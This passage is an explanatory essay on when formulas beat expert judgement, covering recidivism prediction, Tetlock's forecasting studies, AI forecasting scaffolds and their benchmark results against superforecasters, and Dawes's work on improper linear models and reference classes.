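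Some models may also have lost accuracy because doctors used them outside the hospitals where they were developed. In Goldberg's data, the correlation between the five-score formula and the diagnosis ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 across seven hospitals and clinics. The formula beat the typical psychologist at six of them, but at the seventh the psychologist's correlation was 0.43 and the formula's was 0.39. If the change of setting were the main reason for the results in prognosis, the models should have been poorly calibrated, since the share of patients with a given outcome differs between hospitals. But the few studies that checked found the models better calibrated than the clinicians.

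Another likely reason is that the experts were different. Much of the older evidence concerns psychologists and psychiatrists. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists both among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly, along with court judges and stockbrokers. The review lists livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters among those who perform well. Physicians and nurses appear on both lists because they are expert in some of their tasks and not in others.

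### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein started with opposing views on this question. In the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no problem. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition.

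The first condition is a regular environment, with valid signs of what is coming. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information is unlikely to reveal which share will rise, because the price would already reflect it. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn the signs, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

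An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets these conditions. People often feel confident because their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy, and they rarely know where their intuitions come from. Experts can also carry confidence from tasks they have mastered to tasks they have not. For example, an auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much less so at spotting fraud.

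Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas have the clearest advantage over people where the signs are weak. Statistical analysis is better at finding weak signs, and a formula applies them consistently. Their example is personal loans, where few borrowers default and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. Formulas also do better at extremely regular tasks, such as running an airport train, because a person's attention will sometimes lapse. Between these extremes, people usually find simple and valid signs if they get enough practice.

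It can be hard to know how regular an environment is until somebody has tested the experts who work in it. If their success is the only evidence of regularity, the first condition can explain good intuition after the fact but not help predict it. Experiments that vary the feedback and the information avoid this problem.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Two such experiments concern COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants correctly predicted whether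 the defendant would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula with two predictors did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these were unusually good conditions for human judgement. The participants saw a few facts, all of them relevant, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges and probation officers work through long and sometimes contradictory files, and may never find out what happened. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and randomly chose who received feedback. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no predictions for the two sets of COMPAS cases. The figures for people with feedback come from their last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.

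| | Rearrest for any crime | Rearrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression by Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference when about half the defendants were rearrested, but it made a large difference when few were. Without feedback, people greatly overestimated the risk of violent crime, although the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this error. Even so, the participants did worse than they would have by always predicting "no rearrest", and COMPAS only matched that strategy.

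Because the share of correct answers is a poor measure of skill when an event is this rare, Lin and colleagues also checked how well people and formulas ranked offenders by risk. When the descriptions contained only the five basic facts, people without feedback did about as well as the formulas. In two of the sets of cases, the researchers could add ten more facts on matters such as work, education and drinking. These facts improved their regression's rankings but hardly improved people's. In one of these sets, 9% of the offenders later returned to prison. The half that people rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with an expected 50% for a random half. The figure was 74% for the risk-assessment tool in use there and 80% for the regression.

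These results fit Kahneman and Klein's account fairly well. People could use a few strong signs without practice, but they failed to combine many weaker ones. Prompt feedback helped, although much of what people learned from it was how rare violent rearrests are, which is simpler to learn than how to recognise a dangerous defendant. Scientific American reported that researchers who had worked on the earlier study contested the new results. Neither study tested judges or probation officers, whose careers give them far more practice than 50 answers can. The experiments show how feedback and information affect novices, but not whether an experienced judge could make better use of a full file.

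### A checklist

Kahneman and Klein also list what a formula needs in order to work, including the right predictors, a measurable outcome and a stock of similar cases. Together with the evidence above, this suggests asking the following questions before choosing:

1. Are there enough similar past cases, with outcomes that somebody measured reliably? If so, fit a formula and compare it with the expert on holdout data.
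2. If nobody recorded the outcomes, can several experts rate the same cases? Average their ratings, or fit a model to them if having everyone rate every case takes too much time.
3. Does the expert work in a regular environment, and does she quickly learn how her forecasts turned out? If both are true, take her judgement seriously even when she cannot explain it. Do not count her confidence as evidence.
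4. Does she know something that the formula leaves out? If other people can record it reliably, test it as a predictor.
5. Does the decision require a ranking, a probability or a yes-or-no answer? For a probability, check calibration. For a yes-or-no answer, agree on the relative cost of misses and false alarms before comparing anyone's accuracy.
6. Will the formula be used in a new place, or are conditions likely to change? Test it on local cases, and have someone keep checking it, since people tend to become less watchful once an algorithm is in charge.
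7. If the two are about equally accurate, which costs less? A formula also has the advantage of being open to inspection and correction, as the online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) points out, and a rule that adds nothing to a good clinician's judgement might still help a weaker one.

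## What the most accurate human and AI forecasters do

Many of the forecasts people most want are about events with no obvious similar past cases, such as whether a particular government will fall by June. People have no ready formula for these, so they usually turn to experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well this works in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most of his questions had three possible answers: something would stay the same, increase or decrease. For example, an expert might divide 100% between a ruling party keeping its share of seats, gaining seats and losing seats. The experts gave about 82,000 probabilities, both within and outside their specialties.

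The average expert in Tetlock's study did only about as well as chance, which gives each of the three possible answers a probability of one third. Tetlock found no field in which experts clearly beat even crude extrapolation, which predicts either no change or that the recent rate of change will continue. More elaborate statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

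The results suggest that formulas can help forecast more "one-off" events than one might expect. An election happens once, but a party's share of seats has a history, and anyone can forecast that the share will stay the same. The averages also hide a difference between two kinds of expert. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did slightly better than chance, while those who explained most things by one big idea did no better than chance, and did worse than chance on long-range forecasts.

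### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of the five competing groups. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

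Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the results in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. A tutorial of about an hour, on skills such as finding base rates and averaging estimates, improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. Chang and colleagues later estimated the gain at 6% to 11% across the four years. In the first year, people in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

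The third method was tracking. After each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. Those promoted after the first year were on average about 50% more accurate in the second. This is surprising because some of them must have been lucky in the first year, so their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. Unlike the other two methods, tracking was not randomised. It gave people better teammates, a title to live up to and probably more reason to work hard, and the 50% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

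About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at about 0.65. Skill therefore accounts for a good part of the ranking.

Mellers and colleagues also looked for traits and habits that went with accuracy. The best single predictor was how many forecasts a person made on each question, which had a correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy, compared with about 0.2 for a test of abstract reasoning. Part of the advantage of frequent updating comes from the scoring, since the tournament averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open. Someone who revised her forecast on the day of an important announcement scored better than someone who checked a month later, provided she revised in the right direction and by about the right amount.

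### How much the best people calculate

Superforecasters do well on tests of numeracy, but according to Tetlock and Gardner they seldom build formal models. They usually start with a base rate, adjust it for the details of the case, and make many small revisions as news comes in. Many know Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but few use it to calculate a forecast.

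Superforecasters' intuitive adjustments are fairly precise. When researchers rounded probabilities to coarser steps, superforecasters' forecasts lost much more accuracy than ordinary forecasters' did. The difference between a superforecaster's 60% and 63% is therefore often informative, even if she could not derive the extra three points.

The tournament also asked people to explain their forecasts in writing. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Karvetski and colleagues used computer text analysis to compare explanations from forecasters ranging from casual online workers to superforecasters. The best forecasters referred more often to base rates and comparable past cases, and did more to set out and reconcile conflicting arguments. Training and teamwork, which had raised accuracy, also made people's explanations more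 like those of the best forecasters.

That makes it more plausible that these habits help, but forecasters also write their explanations for teammates. A forecaster may settle on a number before looking up the base rate and still write much the same explanation.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues used the tournament data in *Bias, Information, Noise* to find out why training, teamwork and tracking had worked. Their BIN model imagines that all the developments for and against an event add up to one hidden quantity. For an event with a base rate of 50%, this quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the event happens if it ends up above 0. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it:

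reading = bias + information + noise.

Bias shifts all her readings in the same direction. Information is the part of the reading that moves with the hidden quantity. Its variance, γ, is 0 if she knows nothing relevant and 1 if she knows everything. Noise has a variance of δ and is unrelated to the outcome. She turns the reading into a probability as if it contained neither bias nor noise:

forecast = Φ(reading ÷ √(1 − γ)),

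where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

An unbiased forecaster with γ = 0.5 and no noise has an expected Brier score of 0.167. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to her readings raises the score to 0.232, which is hardly better than always saying 50%. If she became more consistent and halved the noise, the score would fall to 0.205. If she instead did a lot of extra research and raised γ from 0.5 to 0.6, with the noise unchanged, it would fall only to 0.218.

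Bias makes forecasts too high or too low on average, information makes them higher for events that happen than for those that don't, and noise makes them vary in ways unrelated to whether the events happen. Satopää and colleagues found that all three methods worked largely by reducing noise. This was unexpected because much of the training was about avoiding biases, and one might expect teamwork to help mainly by letting forecasters share information.

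The finding fits Goldberg's study of psychologists, in which a formula beat the expert it imitated because it left out the random variation in her judgements. It also helps explain how superforecasters do so well without models. If much of a model's advantage comes from being consistent, a disciplined person can get some of it by starting from a base rate each time and revising in small steps.

### How an AI forecaster works

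AI systems have competed in the same kinds of tournament since about 2024. Most of these systems combine a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with a scaffold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the scaffold as a program that uses prompts and tools to take the model through a long research process.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a simple version as a baseline, described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. The program searches for news on the question, summarises it, and sends the summary to the language model with the question, the exact rules for settling it and today's date. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt adds that good forecasters give extra weight to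 the status quo. The program does this five times and submits a combination of the answers.

Much of this routine comes from advice on human forecasting. Tetlock's simplest extrapolation rule was to predict that the status quo would continue, and the two scenarios make the model generate arguments for both sides.

More elaborate scaffolds let the model direct its own research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of the model research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. A "supervisor", also a language model, then reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them. If the supervisor gives a new probability with high confidence, that probability replaces the average of the ten forecasts; otherwise the average stands. Finally, a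 formula moves the result away from 50%.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program in which the model updates a short record after each search. The record contains the model's current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model can take up to ten steps per run, and the program averages the forecasts from five runs.

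One of Murphy's examples shows why repeated runs matter. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs of the same model began at 50% and then followed different search results. In one run, the estimate fell to 5% because attempts at renaming usually fail, rose to 65% when the model read about the president's executive order, and stayed there through seven inconclusive steps. The model finally submitted 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The other four runs missed this, and the average of the five was 57%. The website did not make the change in time, so the average was more accurate than the worst runs but less accurate than the best one.

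### How close AI has come to the best people

Metaculus has compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in six seasons. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, and each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The score for an event that happens is

100 × ln(probability from the bots ÷ probability from the professionals),

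so 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better.

Metaculus reported that bots scored −20.03 against professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025 (p = 0.00001). On a typical question, the bots had given about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals had. The scores in the three earlier seasons were −11.3, −8.9 and −17.7, which showed no sign that the bots were catching up. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25, a shortfall of about 1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935, which is practically no evidence that either team was better.

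Some of the jump between 2025 and 2026 may be due to the questions, which change each season, and the spring comparison used only 99 of them. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. But it does not overlap with the interval for the second quarter of 2025, and two close seasons in a row are unlikely to be a fluke.

Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, down from nine in the spring. The two groups worked under different conditions, though. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, so even their individual forecasts were partly the work of the group. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

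AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August. AI systems finished that cup in first and second place, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches because they are less strict than a direct comparison of teams on the same questions.

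The other main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The rest are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistical series, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher in 30 days. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The p-value for a difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

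A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equal. The comparison here is also indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' services, raises two more objections in *Not So Fast*. It argues that some market questions are easy to settle from records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and that AI systems that see the market price may largely copy it. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but *The Copier Line* provides some support for the concern about copying. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

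Murphy's results are consistent with this. He compared his system with a baseline that uses no language model and instead gives the market price on market questions and the base rate on dataset questions. His system was significantly better overall and on dataset questions. It also scored better on the 200 market questions, but that difference was not statistically significant. Alur and colleagues tested their system without access to prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, where it had a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111 for the market. A weighted average of the two forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect.

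The Metaculus results are better evidence than ForecastBench that AI has caught up with the best human teams, because the bots forecast before anyone knew the outcomes and could not see the professionals' answers. ForecastBench has many more questions but a weaker human comparison. Neither is informative about every kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the risk of a stock market crash. Both people and AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

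### Which parts of the scaffold matter

Changing one part of an AI forecaster and leaving the rest alone is the clearest way to find out where its accuracy comes from. Alur and colleagues did this on 498 ForecastBench questions. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Part | Without it | With it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search directed by the model | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
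| Averaging ten runs | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor that runs extra searches | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Moving the result away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

For comparison, the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 and the public's 0.1451. OpenAI's o3, the best ready-made model tested, scored 0.1221. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the model accounted for most of the improvement from that baseline to the superforecasters' median. The scaffold supplied the rest, which is the range where good forecasters differ from one another.

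#### The base model

Metaculus has compared models by running 65 bots with the same prompt. In spring 2026 the bot with GPT-5.1 came first, although its lead over the next few was within the margin of error. Metaculus also ran some models at both ordinary and higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work for longer before it answers, and the higher setting did better in all eight comparisons.

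*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' research, compares the gains from better models with those from scaffolds. In autumn 2025 the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat the simple baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. New models had been adding about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was worth about six to twelve months of model progress. This probably overstates the benefit of scaffolds, since the five best bots out of more than a hundred will include some lucky ones. But the baseline already had a search step and averaged five runs, so the comparison leaves out the gains from search and averaging.

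Scaffolds seem to have become more important. The best baseline bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring. One reason may be that almost everyone now uses a leading model, so the remaining differences between bots come from something other than the model.

The wording of the prompt matters less than the choice of model. In Metaculus' experiments, no prompt made a weaker model perform as well as a leading one. A prompt tuned by computer to match the crowd's forecasts scored 2.76 points per question on live questions, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt.

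#### Search

Alur and colleagues found that the way the model searched affected how much searching helped. With three searches fixed in advance, one of the two search services they tested gave almost no benefit, scoring 0.1217 compared with 0.1230 for no search. Letting the model choose each search based on earlier results improved the score to 0.1182. This may explain why some earlier studies found that search did not help.

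The effect was far larger on live questions. For 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, much worse than forecasting 50% every time. Without news, a model makes confident forecasts from information that may have become outdated since its training ended. Market prices can partly replace search because they already reflect the news. On ForecastBench's market questions, the price alone improved a model's score from 0.116 to 0.103, while search alone improved it to 0.085.

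Metaculus' own tests are less clear. In spring 2026, Metaculus tried an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven search setups, including one with no search, and most of the differences in results could have been due to chance. The tests used fairly few questions for detecting such differences, and a weaker model may also make poorer use of what it finds. Both sets of tests are consistent with recent news mattering a great deal and the choice of search company mattering little.

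#### Repeated runs and correction

Averaging works because, as the BIN model suggests, runs of the same model differ by chance and some of those differences cancel out. Alur and colleagues saw most of the benefit within five runs and a little more by fifteen. The mean and the median worked almost equally well.

Asking a language model to combine the runs is riskier than averaging them. When the supervisor model had to pick the best of the ten forecasts, it scored 0.1191, worse than the plain average, and when it could write its own number without further research, it scored 0.1168. Alur and colleagues noticed that it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. Only the version that looked up the points of disagreement beat the average. In Murphy's early experiments, a similar supervisor did worse than the plain average, so this gain may not carry over to other systems.

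The final correction deals with a bias. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, for instance 60% when 85% would be right. Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of each forecast by √3:

ln[*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′)] = √3 × ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)].

This correction turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It is a fixed formula with one number, taken from earlier theoretical work, yet it improved the score more than the supervisor did. It is only right for forecasters who are too cautious. Murphy found no clear gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that may already have been close to calibrated.

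### Intuition or calculation inside the model

De Neufville used to think AI would struggle with forecasting because it lacks the sense of how things usually go that people get from life experience. He now thinks this kind of judgement matters less than he believed. He argues that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and that an AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed research. For example, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in official documents to answer a question about Ethiopia.

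Some of the evidence supports him. AI first matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, where looking up numbers helps. In Metaculus' survey of bot makers in autumn 2025, 40% of the top 15 said that their bots calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the bottom half of the prizewinners. But makers whose bots do this may also be more careful in other ways. When Murphy gave his system base rates directly, its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it could already find better data by searching.

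Murphy also ran a more direct test, on 80 questions. In the ordinary version, the language model read the new evidence and wrote down a new probability. In the explicit version, it rated from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. A program then applied a version of Bayes' theorem:

new log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if no + 0.5)].

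The factor α reduces the weight of each piece of evidence because the pieces can overlap, as when ten articles report the same announcement. With ratings of 8 and 4, a starting probability of 50% and α = 0.35, the new probability is 56%.

The explicit version did worse, even though Murphy had chosen α on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the formula. When the results are converted to Brier scores, its best variant scored 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own updates and 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone. *AI Forecasting in 2026* also notes that prompts built around Bayesian updating did poorly in two small experiments.

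Calculation may still be useful to a language model. The formula may have failed because its inputs were bad, since the ratings were judgements on a crude scale. For one source of economic statistics, Murphy found that the language model had trouble interpreting the raw figures, so his program now bypasses it and submits the probability from a simple statistical model. Keeping structured notes, which makes reasoning more explicit without using a formula, improved the forecasts of two of the three language models he tested. On market questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score improved from about 0.045 to 0.025, while GPT-5.4 showed no gain.

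By the definitions used so far, an AI forecaster is a mixture. The searches, the number of runs, the averaging and the √3 are written rules that anyone could inspect. The probability from each run is harder to classify. A language model is a program and, like an explicit model, would in principle give the same answer if the input and random draws were the same. But nobody can read a rule from its billions of weights, and in normal use its answers vary between runs, as a person's might. In the WorldAtlas example, the last drop, from 65% to 28%, came without a new search result or a visible calculation. The early fall to 5% rested on a "base rate" of under 1% for successful renamings, but the record of the run contains no count of past cases to support that rate.

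An AI model's written reasoning cannot establish how it reached its forecast, because it may have arrived at the number another way. The same is true of superforecasters. One useful experiment would give the same model the same evidence with and without the ability to run code, a comparison that the tests of search and averaging do not make. Another would change a base rate in the model's notes and check whether the forecast moves by as much as the written reasoning implies.

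## Choosing the predictors

Anyone who makes a forecast, by formula or by judgement, has to decide which information to use and how much weight to give each piece. The choice of information usually matters more than the best-fitting weights, which a computer can calculate precisely.

The classic evidence comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). A linear model adds up its predictors, each multiplied by a weight. Dawes calls the model "proper" if the weights are those that best predict the outcome, as in ordinary regression, and "improper" if they are set in any other way. Improper weights may come from intuition or from a model of an expert's ratings, as in Goldberg's study, or they may all be equal, or even random.

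### Equal and random weights

One of Dawes's examples used entrance exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how highly faculty rated 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The faculty rated the students in 1969, one to five years after admission. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty ratings, although only 23 students could be used for that comparison. The correlation was 0.38 for a regression on holdout data and 0.48 for a model that weighted the predictors equally.

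Equal weighting only makes sense when the predictors are on a common scale, but exam scores ran into the hundreds and grades only went up to 4. Dawes therefore standardised each predictor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

With his colleague Corrigan, he had also tried random weights on five sets of judgements. They fixed the direction of each weight beforehand, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, and drew its size at random. They did this 10,000 times for each set. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

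| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on holdout data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
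| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Random weights did better than the judges in four of the five tasks and equally well in the fifth. Overall, they did about as well as the models of the judges. Goldberg had found that a model of a psychologist predicts better than the psychologist. The model is more consistent than she is, but these results suggest that her weights contain little useful information beyond the direction of each predictor.

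Regression clearly beat equal weights only in the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients for each of the 11 predictors. The Illinois data had nine students per predictor (90 students and 10 predictors), and the regression's correlation fell from 0.69 on the data used to fit it to 0.57 on holdout data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones. With fewer cases, the variance from estimating the weights adds more error than the bias from making them equal.

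### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose three standardised predictors each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and of 0.3 with one another. For an equally weighted sum of *m* predictors,

correlation with the outcome = *m* × *a* ÷ √[*m* + *m*(*m* − 1) × *b*],

where *a* is the average correlation of the predictors with the outcome and *b* is their average correlation with one another. This gives 0.55, and no other weights can do better here because the three predictors are equally good. Weighting them 1, 2 and 3 instead lowers the correlation only to 0.53. Adding three useless predictors with the same weight as the others lowers it to 0.43, and getting the direction of one good predictor wrong lowers it to 0.26.

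Two sums with different weights tend to rank cases in much the same order, especially if the predictors are positively correlated. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. This rises to 0.93 if *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if they have a correlation of −0.5. Equal weights therefore work best when good signs tend to occur together. They also require that a higher value of each predictor always be a good sign or always a bad one, whatever the values of the others. Blood pressure would fail this test as a predictor of health unless it were recoded as the distance from normal, because very high and very low readings are both bad signs.

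Goldberg's psychiatric data show the same pattern. Weighting all 11 test scores equally gave a correlation of 0.34 with the diagnosis. An equal-weight formula with just five of them did better, and nearly as well as the best weights on all 11.

### Knowing what to look at

Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each biopsy, and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' ratings of the individual features did predict survival. The regression could do this only because the doctors knew which features to look for.

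Two predictors can be enough if they are the right ones. Dawes predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a later sample of 27 people, the difference correlated 0.40 with happiness, although neither frequency alone was a significant predictor. In a third sample the correlation was 0.81, but those people rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have influenced their ratings. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) mentions a participant who decided to divorce after seeing her totals. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right variables, and that simply adding them is then enough.

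Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test of random weights with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall ratings and weighted sums of the seven predicted the supervisor's later rating of job performance. In one simulation they used the same random positive weights for all candidates, and in another they drew new weights for each candidate.

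| Sample | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Simple sum | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Food retailer, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

At the food retailer, all 10,000 sets of consistent random weights beat the psychologists in both samples. At the financial firm, 77% did, though by a small margin on average. The regression figures are too high because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested the weights on the same candidates. A standard correction lowers them to about 0.18, 0.36 and 0.27, which leaves regression with no advantage over a simple sum at the financial firm and a small one at the retailer.

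Each sample pools the judgements of 23 to 30 psychologists, so some of the inconsistency may come from psychologists weighting the qualities differently from one another. The employers still needed the psychologists, who also made the seven ratings, but they would have done better to keep the ratings and add them up. The same division of labour, in which people supply the predictors and a formula combines them, may explain why a regression with four well-chosen predictors did nearly as well as the best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge.

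### Choosing a reference class

In a judgemental forecast, choosing a reference class is much like choosing predictors, because each feature that the past cases must share is in effect a predictor. Suppose a bank manager has records of 200 past loans and wants to estimate the chance that a new restaurant will miss a loan payment.

| Reference class | Loans | Missed payments | Base rate | Standard error |
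|---|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Restaurants | 30 | 12 | 40% | 8.9 points |
| Restaurants less than a year old | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 11.7 points |

The standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the base rate and *n* the number of cases. It is roughly how much the base rate would vary by chance between samples of that size. The manager could start from 12.5%, 20% or 40%, depending on which class she chooses, and all three figures would correctly summarise her records.

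Narrowing the group from all businesses to restaurants looks informative. The other 170 borrowers missed payments 16% of the time, and the 24-point gap between them and restaurants is about two and a half times its standard error. Narrowing the group further to new restaurants is much less convincing. If their true risk were 40%, a group of eight would still have at most one missed payment about 11% of the time. One more missed payment would have doubled the base rate to 25%. The standard error is also unreliable with so few cases, and a better method for small samples gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 47%.

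A narrower class is more relevant, which reduces bias, but it contains fewer cases, which increases variance. Suppose that the true risks are 20% for all businesses, 40% for restaurants and 35% for new restaurants. With samples of these sizes, the typical error in estimating the risk for a new restaurant would be about 15 points using the widest class, 10 using the middle one and 17 using the narrowest. The middle class is best, even though its estimates are five points too high on average. With 800 new restaurants on record instead of eight, the narrowest class would have by far the smallest error.

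The manager can use more than one class. She could count each of the eight new restaurants fully and each of the other 22, which missed 11 payments, as half a case. That gives 6.5 missed payments out of 19, or 34%. If she counted the others as a quarter of a case each, she would get 28%. To choose the weight, she still has to judge how similar an old restaurant is to a new one.

How she found the feature also matters. If being a restaurant had nothing to do with missing payments, a group of 30 would have 12 or more missed payments only about once in 200 times. But if she looked through 50 unrelated features, each shared by 30 borrowers, there would be a more than one in five chance that at least one looked this risky. She should trust a feature more if she had a reason to choose it before looking at the outcomes.

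### When the list of predictors keeps changing

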